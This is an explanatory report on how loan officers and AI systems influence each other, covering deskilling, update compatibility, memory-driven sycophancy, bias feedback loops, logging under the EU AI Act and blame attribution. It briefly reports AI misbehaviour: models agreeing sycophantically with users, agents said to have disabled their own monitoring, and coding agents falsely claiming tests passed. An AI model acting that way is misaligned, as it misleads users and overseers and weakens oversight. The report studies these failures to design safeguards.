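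Beginners may gain from AI because it shows them what to look for, while experts already know this and only get less practice. The Norwegian trial supports only part of this explanation. Both groups went through the same three periods, and only the less experienced doctors' detection rate rose significantly with the AI. After the AI was removed, the less experienced doctors did not clearly keep that gain, and the experienced doctors showed no clear loss. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order.

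### If the AI is always available

A bank might reply that fading skill does not matter as long as the AI keeps running. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the Polish study, makes a careful version of this argument. It describes "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus on other parts of the work. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. The letter compares this shift to the use of calculators and autopilot, and argues that it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

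"Misleading" is the condition that matters most in the loan example. The AI is available for all 1,000 applications throughout, yet the pair's errors rise from 66 to 81 because the officer loses the skill she uses to catch the AI's mistakes. The bank could then let the AI decide alone, but it would still have 80 errors, 14 more than the pair used to make. By contrast, a working calculator almost never gives a wrong sum, so its user has hardly any mistakes to catch.

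In Poland, examinations with the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before its introduction. The study therefore provides no evidence that using the AI more than made up for any loss. Doctors might have redirected their effort to more serious growths, since the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. But advanced adenomas were rare, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

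In the same exchange of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the AI's markers may miss unmarked growths. Budzyń and colleagues reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also cite aviation research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills, so autopilot is a poor example of a tool that makes skill loss harmless.

The reply is sound when the AI alone is more accurate than any available pair of person and AI, and the bank has another way to handle the AI's failures and outages. The officer's skill at assessing loans would then add little, but the bank would have to stop counting her signature as a safeguard.

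### How an organisation would notice

The bank can have the officer decide some applications without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling such work to maintain skill and to measure performance with and without AI separately. Doing this on live applications would add about three errors per 100, because the officer errs on 10% alone and 6.6% with the AI. Using past applications with known outcomes avoids that harm, but leaves out applicants the bank refused.

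*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes that clinicians periodically handle cases without AI. It points out that harder cases tend to receive more AI support, so poor results after heavy support may be due to the cases rather than the support, and it recommends testing on matched or comparable cases. The bank could also choose its test files at random, but it would need nearly 1,800 files in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the officer's solo error rate from 10% to 13% at the usual 5% significance level.

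A more efficient test would use past files on which the AI was wrong. The officer's skill loss cuts the share of these she gets right alone from 75% to 37.5%, and about 25 such files per test would be enough to detect the drop. The bank should mix them with ordinary files so she cannot guess the pattern. Even so, she may work harder than usual if she knows she is being tested, so the test can miss a decline in her everyday attention.

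**Planted errors.** To check everyday attention, the bank can insert a few wrong recommendations into her normal work and count how many she catches. Someone has to prepare these errors and correct any she accepts before they reach an applicant. If the bank replaced 20 right recommendations in every 1,000, the AI would appear to err on 10% of applications instead of 8%, so the bank should tell her afterwards which errors it planted, or she would learn to trust the AI less than it deserves. The bank also learns only about the weaknesses that someone thought to test. An officer may catch every misread payslip and still accept the AI's poor judgement of a promised pay rise.

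A general warning is unlikely to help someone who misses many of an AI's errors. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two image-classification experiments in which the quality of the AI's advice declined over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

**Override rates.** The bank can also easily count how often the officer overrules the AI, because the decisions are already on file. But the count means little until the bank compares it with the AI's actual accuracy. If an officer overruled the AI on 80 applications chosen at random, her override rate would match the AI's 8% error rate, although only about six of those overrides would be right. The bank should therefore calculate separately how often she accepts correct recommendations and how often she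 accepts wrong ones, as Li and Steyvers did.

| | At the start | Loses skill | Keeps skill but trusts the AI more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overruled | 46 | 31 | 31 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 904 of 920 | 904 of 920 | 904 of 920 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 of 80 | 65 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
| Pair's errors | 66 | 81 | 81 |
| Officer's errors when working alone | 100 | 130 | 100 |

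The officer goes from overruling the AI on 4.6% of applications to 3.1%, which could be mistaken for growing efficiency, but she also goes from accepting 63% of its wrong recommendations to accepting 81%, and that is hard to dismiss. Her final decisions would look the same whether she had lost skill or just trusted the AI more. Testing her without the AI would show which. In the last column, she can still correctly decide on her own 60 of the 80 applications the AI gets wrong, but she now overrules it on only 15 of them. The bank needs to know the cause because an officer who has lost skill needs practice, while one who trusts the AI too much needs to see where it fails.

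Incomplete feedback on outcomes also limits this method, because the bank can score only the loans it granted, and only after the borrowers have had time to default.

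## How the AI changes to fit its user, and what happens when both change

The bank can attribute a change in the pair's results to the officer only if the AI has stayed the same, but many AI systems change. Some store information about their users or learn from users' corrections, and suppliers replace old versions with new ones.

### How an AI system adapts

The quickest kind of adaptation leaves the model itself unchanged. A developer can give a language model a memory by storing facts about the user, or whole past conversations, and inserting them as text before each new question. The model then answers differently, and deleting the text undoes the change.

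A system can also learn from what users do with its output. Moghaddam and Alipour describe agents that infer a user's preferences from the edits she makes in ordinary work. In their factory example, a worker who keeps waving a robot aside at a handover shows what pace he prefers. A loan officer's overrides are harder to interpret because they can be mistakes. When the officer and the system together make 66 errors, she overrules 46 recommendations, 30 correctly and 16 mistakenly. A supplier that treated every override as a correction would train the system on those 16 mistakes, and would also count her acceptance of 50 wrong recommendations as confirmation.

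Developers can also train a model to work with one person, for example by using samples of that person's decisions to teach it which cases to pass on. Such a model might send applications from self-employed people to an officer who judges them well, but decide them itself when it works with someone else. If the officer's skill later faded, the model would keep sending her those applications until someone retrained it.

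A version update differs from all of these because the supplier usually makes it for every customer at once, regardless of what any one officer has learned about the old version. Moghaddam and Alipour found that researchers studying adaptive systems rarely specify how developers should validate, introduce or withdraw an update. They suggest running the new version alongside the old one before activating it, and keeping the option to return to the old one.

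### When a more accurate version makes the pair worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested updates to Marvin, the AI that advised online workers on the simulated assembly line. Each worker judged 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first and 85% after an update halfway through.

For one group of workers, the update only removed failures. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before and only on small blue squares afterwards. These workers did better after the update. For another group, the update made Marvin fail on objects it had judged correctly before. These workers did worse than workers whose Marvin was never updated, because they had to learn the new pattern of failures.

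A more accurate Marvin could still lower workers' earnings if they no longer knew when it failed, because accepting right advice earned them 4 cents and accepting wrong advice lost them 16. A worker who knew exactly when the old Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. The update made Marvin five percentage points more accurate, which could raise that average to 3.4 cents at most, but a worker who accepted all of the new Marvin's advice would average only 1 cent.

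Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves this knowledge with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

The researchers calculated this score for credit-risk models trained first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models ranked borrowers by risk more accurately, but they scored only 0.66 and 0.63, meaning they got more than a third of the cases wrong that the earlier models had right. A bank's routine update would probably introduce fewer new errors, since a model trained on 200 examples is unusually crude.

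An update with a high score can still cause harm. The next table compares two updates to the loan system, each of which reduces its errors from 80 to 60.

| Version | AI's errors | AI errors the officer catches | Right advice she overrules | Pair's errors | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 30 | 16 | 66 | – |
| Fixes 20 errors she used to miss | 60 | 30 | 16 | 46 | 100% |
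| Fixes the 30 she used to catch, adds 10 new ones | 60 | 0 | 16 | 76 | 98.9% |

In the last row, the new errors are on files where she has learned to trust the AI, so she accepts them all. The pair now makes 10 more errors than before and 16 more than the AI would alone. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it adds no errors where a particular user trusts the system, and the bank needs to check for this property.

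Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

total loss = L + λ · D.

Here L is the ordinary loss on all cases, D is the new model's loss on the cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much those cases count. In Bansal and colleagues' simulations, developers could gain some compatibility while giving up little accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the penalty to individual users. The benefit varied widely between users, and some versions of the method made the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy worse.

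The assembly-line experiment isolates one mechanism, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, but the officer reads the file and could notice some new errors without help. The workers' results also stabilised again once they had learned the new pattern, though the officer would need longer to learn it.

### Matching the officer's judgement or correcting it

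If a supplier adapts the AI to the officer, it can train the system to match her judgement, which may win her trust, or to correct it, which can make the pair more accurate. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model the conflict between these aims. In their model, a person who feels sure keeps her own answer whatever the AI recommends. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with probability r, where

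r = 1 − (share of her confident answers that the AI contradicts).

Suppose the officer is sure about 800 applications, of which she gets 40 wrong, and unsure about 200, of which she gets 60 wrong. The AI contradicts her on 80 of the 800, so r is 0.9. If it gets 20 of the 200 wrong, the pair can expect 40 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 64 errors. The next table compares this AI with two that always agree with her when she is sure.

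| AI | Contradicts her when she is sure | AI's errors when she is unsure | Chance that she follows it | Pair's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 90% | 64 |
| Matches her, equally good on the rest | 0 | 20 of 200 | 100% | 60 |
| Matches her, worse on the rest | 0 | 30 of 200 | 100% | 70 |

According to the model, the pair would do better if the AI repeated all 40 of her confident mistakes, provided it stayed as accurate where she needs help. Amin and colleagues argue that a single AI model usually cannot do both. They prove, for a simple class of models, that as a model approaches the best possible match with the person, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy by a larger amount on the cases where she is unsure. The proof assumes that the two aims continue to conflict.

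Their solution is to train one model to match the person and another to correct her, and to show the advice of whichever is more confident. Under further assumptions, the gain over the best single model is at least

κ · μ · p(1 − p) · D² / 2.

Here p is the share of cases in which the officer is sure, D is the distance between the two models' parameters, and μ measures how quickly the loss grows as a model moves away from its best settings. The factor κ is 2α − 1, where α is her accuracy when she is sure. Her α is 95%, so κ is 0.9. If her confident answers were no better than chance, κ would be zero and the formula would not guarantee any gain.

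Amin and colleagues tested the idea on images of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated human decisions using 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 images. The simulated person was right 65.1% of the time without AI.

| AI | AI alone | Simulated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to match the person | 61.7% | 60.7% |
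| Trained to correct the person | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, the more confident one advises | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The best human-AI pair used the two-model system, but that pair was 7.5 points less accurate than the system alone. The pair showed augmentation, meaning it did better than the person alone, but not complementarity, which would require it to beat the system as well. The simulation assumes that agreement wins trust, so it cannot test whether real people would respond that way.

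The model assumes that a confident person never listens to the AI, so it counts no benefit from correcting her. But the officer is confident in 40 of her 100 errors, and the original AI gets 30 of those cases right. If the AI always agreed with her when she was confident, their shared errors would rise from 20 to 50, and no disagreement would prompt anyone to recheck those files.

### Does personalisation increase sycophancy?

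An assistant that agrees whenever its user is sure comes close to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Because the user may be right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted as sycophancy only agreement with claims that a model should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

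The user's profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, which suggests that the match between profile and message mattered. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, but no weaker when the stakes were higher.

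Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not hint at wrongdoing. The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points.

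| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a memory profile | Change with past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of their effect. Llama 4 Scout also became more sycophantic after long conversations that contained nothing about the user, so personal information is not the only cause.

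Both studies found that memory usually increases sycophancy, but the small or absent effects in Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1 suggest that personalisation need not increase it. Neither study measures how often memory makes AI more sycophantic at work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users and messages designed to invite agreement, while Jain, Park and colleagues tested personal advice, where sympathetic answers may be more likely than in a loan assessment.

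A firm that tunes its own assistant can also encourage sycophancy by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers chose 20 qualities likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small model with each set of rules. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the rules rewarded the opposite quality. The difference is modest, and its direction varied when the qualities were chosen at random.

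At the bank, keeping the officer's first answer out of the AI's input may not work if the AI has a memory profile of her. If the profile records that she distrusts seasonal income, a language model can guess her answer on a seasonal worker's application. The assistant could also endorse a false memory. For example, the officer might mistakenly write that she and the assistant agreed last month to ignore overtime pay, and a sycophantic assistant would confirm it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, includes questions about past events that the assistant has no record of.

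One way to check for the problem is to give the assistant files with known mistakes, with and without the officer's profile, and compare how often it points them out. Asking officers how much they like the assistant would not reveal the problem. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic answers increased users' trust and dependence and made them less willing to take responsibility in conflicts with other people.

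### Models of mutual adaptation

Only seven of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed studied mutual adaptation. By contrast, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) classified about 84% of the papers in its analysis as two-way. Its search terms included "co-adaptation", so a high share is unsurprising. Much of that work concerns robots, and many of the studies had fewer than 50 participants.

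In a study by Nikolaidis and colleagues (2016), 69 people worked with a robot on a table-carrying task. The partners could turn the table in either of two directions to get it through a doorway, and one direction worked better. In the researchers' Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, people respond only to the last few moves. If the robot has been trying to turn the table the other way, the person switches to the robot's direction with probability α, a measure of her adaptability.

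In the simplest version, the chance that she has switched after n such attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

If α, the person's chance of switching to the robot's choice at each attempt, is 0.5, the chance that she has switched after three attempts is 88%, compared with 14% if α is 0.05. The robot has to estimate α from her reactions. If it starts by treating the two values as equally likely, two refusals reduce the probability that she is adaptable to 22%. The robot persists with an adaptable person and gives way to a stubborn one to avoid losing her trust. Teams with this robot did better than teams whose robot had learned to follow the person's preference, and people trusted the two robots about equally.

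The method suits tasks where the designers know which strategy is better. Designers of a loan system don't know this, and if the AI persisted until the officer always gave way, the pair would make the same 80 errors that the AI makes alone.

### Loops that amplify bias

Mutual adaptation can also make both partners worse. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers labelled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

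Another 50 people then judged new sets, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's, also shifted, from 49.9% "sad" before they worked with the model to 61.4% in the last block of trials. When other people's answers replaced the model's, the researchers found no significant shift.

The model amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. People had judged only 63% of the sets correctly. When Glickman and Sharot trained a model on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. A model that finds no useful pattern makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer. If loan officers refused 53% of borderline applications without a consistent reason, a system trained on their decisions might refuse them all. When the training answers were accurate but had the same slight bias,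 the model's bias stayed at 3%.

The same influence can also help. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots went right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but both algorithms had the same measured influence. The bank therefore can't rely on the officer to report that the AI has changed her judgement.

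The face experiment tested both halves of a feedback loop but not the whole loop, because different people took part at each stage and the researchers did not retrain the model on the last group's answers. It is therefore unclear whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink if the same partners continued. The bank could interrupt such a loop by retraining the system on whether borrowers repaid instead of on what officers decided. But repayment is known only for granted loans, so this would not correct a growing tendency to refuse them.

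### Limiting harm over several rounds

A supplier can limit one kind of harm without predicting how both partners will change, which is difficult. In *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) have the person list her candidate answers in each round of a conversation and the AI reply with its own list. They call it counterfactual harm when the AI's list omits the right answer even though the person's list contained it. A complementarity error occurs when the right answer is on neither the person's final list nor the AI's.

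The user chooses a target rate ε for harm. Once the right answer to a case is known, the method adjusts a threshold τ:

τ → max{0, τ + η(E − ε)}.

E is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A higher threshold lets more of the person's candidates stay on the AI's list. After T cases, the average rate of harm is at most

ε + (1 + η) / (ηT).

With ε = 5% and η = 0.1, the limit is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. A second threshold controls complementarity errors in the same way. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the person's behaviour, so it holds even if she learns, tires or starts to trust the AI more.

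Noorani and colleagues tried the method with 50 people who saw an image for one second and estimated how many shapes it contained. Participants gave a range of three numbers, saw the AI's list, and could then revise their range. With a 5% target for harm, people whose first range contained the right number dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's list included it and in 35.3% when the list omitted it. A looser target led more people to drop right answers, as the researchers expected.

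The method controls what the AI's list omits, and the person may still abandon a right answer for other reasons. Three further limits matter for the bank:

- A 5% target would change little. The original AI contradicts a right answer from the officer on 60 of 1,000 applications, or 6%, so the bank would need a lower target.
- The AI could meet both targets by always listing both "grant" and "refuse", which would tell the officer nothing.
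- The method needs the right answer after every case, which the bank does not have.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also set rules for how a model should treat its user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

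In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, and to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the person's final decision. It also asks Claude to be open about its own mistakes and how confident it is.

These aims can conflict. Suppose the officer tells an assistant only to confirm her refusals. If it followed that instruction literally, it would do what she asked but could hide the misread payslip from her. An assistant that balanced these aims well would point out that the salary looks monthly, show her the line on the payslip and leave the decision to her. It would also tell her if it had misread the figure itself in an earlier answer. The rules state what developers intend, but models differed in the sycophancy tests, so the bank has reason to check how each new version behaves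 on the bank's own files.

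## Keeping records that let an error be traced

The bank can learn from tests on known files that a new version misreads payslips, but not whether a misreading caused a particular refusal. To find that out, it needs a record made while the officer and the AI were deciding. The next table shows such a record for the payslip incident, with invented details. For each item in the record, the last column gives a question that nobody could answer reliably without it.

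| Item | Entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Application form; payslip showing 4,000 for one month | Was the information wrong before the AI or the officer used it? |
| Model version | 3.2, in use for three weeks | Did an update introduce the error? |
| Memory and personal settings | Profile: "rarely opens documents"; short display on | Did adaptation to the officer change what the AI did? |
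| AI's output and confidence | Income 4,000 a year; refuse; 94% | Did the AI make the error, and did it signal any doubt? |
| Officer's first judgement | Refuse, before she saw the recommendation | Did she reach the wrong answer before the AI advised it? |
| What she saw, and for how long | Summary with the AI's income figure, 40 seconds; no payslip | Could she have caught the error? |
| Final decision | Refuse, signed by the officer | Did the error reach the applicant, and who let it through? |
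| Reason for override | None, because she agreed | If she had overruled the AI, did she know something it did not? |

When the applicant complains, an investigator can work through these entries in order. The payslip is correct, so the error began when the AI read the salary as 4,000 a year. The officer's first judgement was also to refuse, because the summary she saw contained the AI's income figure. She could not have caught the error from that screen. If the file had held only the two answers, the investigator might have concluded that the AI and the officer had made separate mistakes.

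The settings show that the system had stopped displaying documents because it had learned that the officer rarely opened them, which is why the payslip was missing. Running the previous version on the stored payslip would help show whether the update introduced the misreading. If the old version makes the same mistake, the bank should look for other applicants it refused for the same reason.

Viewing time is weaker evidence than the other entries. Software can record that a page was open for 40 seconds, but not whether the officer read it. If the payslip had been on the screen, she could have caught the error, and the bank would also have to ask whether her workload allowed more than 40 seconds.

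Experiments on AI agents support keeping inputs and settings as well as outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected complete logs of 220 failed tasks and asked a language model to find the step that had made failure inevitable. It found the right step in 30% of the logs. The share fell to 17% when the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system's setup. The tasks were the same, so the missing information explains the drop. Letting the model rerun parts of a task raised the share from 30% to 33%.

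### When the decision cannot be repeated

Rerunning a decision works only if the bank can restore the conditions in which the AI made it. A year later, the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the AI, and the officer's memory profile will have changed. The record therefore needs a copy of the profile text from the day of the decision, because a link would lead to the current one. It also needs to identify the decisions the supplier used to train that version, in case the AI learned the error from the officer.

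Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same version with the same profile can give a different answer. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, recommends recording the random draws behind the original run, so that an investigator can change one step and keep the rest of the randomness fixed. Even this may not reproduce the output exactly, because the output can depend on how a supplier's servers group requests.

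Nobody can rerun the officer's decision. Suppose she overrules the AI and gives the reason "seasonal income too uncertain". She may have learned this from unpaid loans, or from a year of reading the AI's refusals of seasonal workers. Her first judgement doesn't show which, because working with an AI can shift that too, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment.

The bank can't tell these explanations apart from a single record, but a series of records can help. If she granted loans to some applicants in her first month and refused similar ones in her twelfth, the bank can check what changed in between. A run of defaults or a new lending policy could explain the shift. If the bank finds neither, the AI's influence becomes a more likely explanation.

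### How well errors can be located in long logs

An AI agent may take more than a hundred steps on one task, and the step that reveals a problem is often not the one that caused it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even with a complete log, the explanation of an error can be wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find the cause of a failure. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15–30% of the labels.

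The model was best at identifying the agent when it read the whole log at once (53.5% accuracy), and best at identifying the step when it read one step at a time (14.2%). On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the exact step.

Later methods do better. The second and third rows of the next table come from Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*.

| Logs and model | Right agent or role | Exact step |
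|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (November 2026) | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, averaging 156 steps, GLM-5.3-Flash (November 2026) | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The two Who&When results are not fully comparable because Luo and colleagues always told the model the correct answer to the failed task, while the 2025 figures average tests with and without it. But the method clearly matters. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 simply read the whole log, it found 28.3% of the steps. Luo and colleagues work backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and repeated numbers or phrases, and show the model only the linked steps in detail. On the long logs, giving GLM-5.3-Flash the full text instead lowered its accuracy from 23.6% to 19.3%. The bank should therefore store complete records but give an investigator a selection to start from.

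People also find long logs difficult. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 computer science students label the 1,140 logs behind the last row of the table. When two students labelled the same log, they chose the same role in 66.1% of comparisons and the same step in only 40.3%. The right answer may therefore be debatable in some of the cases the models missed.

The answer also depends on the rule for choosing a step. Zhang, Feng and colleagues choose the step that introduced the error, unless someone repaired it. Chen and colleagues choose the missed check if a later participant was supposed to catch the error and still could have. If the payslip had been on the officer's screen and checking income had been her job, the first rule would select the AI's misreading and the second her check. An investigator should report both, since preventing the next error may require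 changing either one.

These benchmarks contain only AI agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The researchers used a language model to find places where the programmer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. A second check by the model rejected almost half of these findings as unsupported by the conversation, leaving 16,118.

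The log did not show the cause in 26.9% of these breakdowns, or in about half of those where the problem was faulty code. An unclear or incomplete instruction from the programmer contributed to 15.4% of all the breakdowns. Two researchers labelled a sample of 100 and agreed on the cause in 65% of cases. The model matched their final labels in 72%.

The logs had gaps that a bank could avoid. Most did not record which model the programmer was using. They also missed corrections that programmers made directly in the code without telling the agent. The bank would have the same gap if an officer retyped an income figure without leaving a record of the original.

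An agent's account of what it did can be false, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) illustrates. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports by the agent in 22.6% of breakdowns, such as claims that tests had succeeded when they had not. Separate software should therefore record what the agent did, and the agent's explanation can be stored beside that record as another output to check.

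### Logging duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12, which applies to them from December 2027, requires them to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and monitor its operation in use. Article 19 requires the supplier to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

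These duties would not guarantee a record like the one in the payslip example. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Those logs must identify the people who verified a result. Mahale points out that credit scoring has no such minimum. A European standard on logging may fill the gap, but its draft was not public when he wrote in September 2026.

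*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures in how people and AI share the work. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes from one to the other, when a person checks the output, how mistakes are repaired and who owns the final decision. A log containing only "refuse, 94%" and a signature might meet the duty to keep logs, but it would not show that the officer had no means of catching the error. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more generally that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still fail to support human oversight.

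Six months is also too short for lending, since a borrower may default years after the officer granted the loan. The Act sets six months as a minimum and requires a period suited to the system's purpose, so the bank has grounds to keep records longer where data protection law allows. The bank should also secure access to the supplier's logs by contract, because the supplier may hold the AI's reading of the payslip while the bank holds the officer's decision, and tracing the error requires both.

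Applicants can already ask for explanations, although the logging duties have not yet begun. According to Mahale, since August 2026 Article 86 has given people affected by such a decision a right to learn what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The bank does not have to explain how the AI produced its output. But if it tells the applicant that it refused the loan because their income is 4,000 a year, the applicant can spot the mistake.

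### Worker privacy and the cost of records

The payslip record protects the officer, because it shows that she could not have caught the error. But her manager could use the same entries to rank officers by speed or question everyone who often overrules the AI. Officers who expected this might leave documents open longer than they need to, or stop overruling the AI when they doubt it. The records would then be more intrusive and less useful for tracing errors.

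The law does not remove this conflict. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives about a high-risk system used in the workplace, but informing them does not limit what a manager does with the logs. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual who oversaw the AI. Adding that person's identity would have made the logs more complete, but might have conflicted with data privacy.

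*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends limiting what an organisation uses such records for, who can open them and how long it keeps them. It also calls for a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. At the bank, an investigator could open an officer's viewing times only when someone contests a decision, while managers would see totals for the whole department. The officer should be able to see her own records, since she may need them to defend herself.

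The logging platform in *Traccia* (2026) removes sensitive details before storage. This also protects applicants, but it can destroy the evidence of an error. If the software blanked out the salary on the payslip, nobody could show that the AI had misread it. The bank could keep the payslip in the restricted loan file and put only a hash, a short code calculated from the payslip, in the general log. The hash would reveal any later change to the payslip.

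Storing text is cheap. The agent logs used in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) have a median length of 286,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly a megabyte of text. Setting up the logging can also take little staff time. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* spent about 32 hours on it.

Searching the logs takes more work than keeping them. In Luo and colleagues' tests on long logs, their method used about 22,000 tokens per log, while checking every step in turn used up to 950,000. The bank can limit this work by recording every decision automatically and investigating only contested decisions and a random sample. The sample matters because applicants who never learn of an error will not contest it.

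Privacy is therefore a better reason than storage cost to delete records. The bank could delete viewing times once the period for contesting a decision has passed, but keep the first judgements and final decisions for longer, under a code instead of the officer's name. It could then no longer tell how long she spent on an old file, but it could still see how her judgement had changed since she began working with the AI.

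## Calculating each party's share in an error

The record of the payslip incident shows what the AI and the officer did. To work out how much each contributed to the refusal, an investigator also has to ask what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. Philosophers call this counterfactual reasoning. The simplest test is whether the error would still have occurred without a party's action. By this test, the AI's misreading of the salary was a cause.

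This test fails when another cause would have taken over. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so by this test she didn't cause it to break. They use a definition of cause that holds fixed what Billy actually did. Since he didn't throw, the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw counts as a cause.

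The same problem can arise with the 20 applications that the officer and the AI both get wrong. Suppose she copies the AI's wrong answer to one of them without opening the file. If the AI had made no recommendation, she would have opened the file and made the same mistake. The recommendation still caused the error, because she copied it and did not open the file.

### Blameworthiness depends on the comparison

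A cause is not yet a share. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the degree of blameworthiness of an action a, compared with an alternative a′, as

max{0, P(error | a) − P(error | a′)} · (N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}) / N.

The difference between the two probabilities is how much more likely the action made the error. The fraction reduces this figure if the alternative had a higher cost c, in effort, time or danger. N must be larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives them less weight. Suppose a second look at a file would have cut the chance of an error from 8% to 3% but taken the officer ten minutes. With N set at 40 minutes, her degree of blameworthiness for skipping it is 0.05 × (40 − 10)/40, or about 0.04. If she had several alternatives, her degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives.

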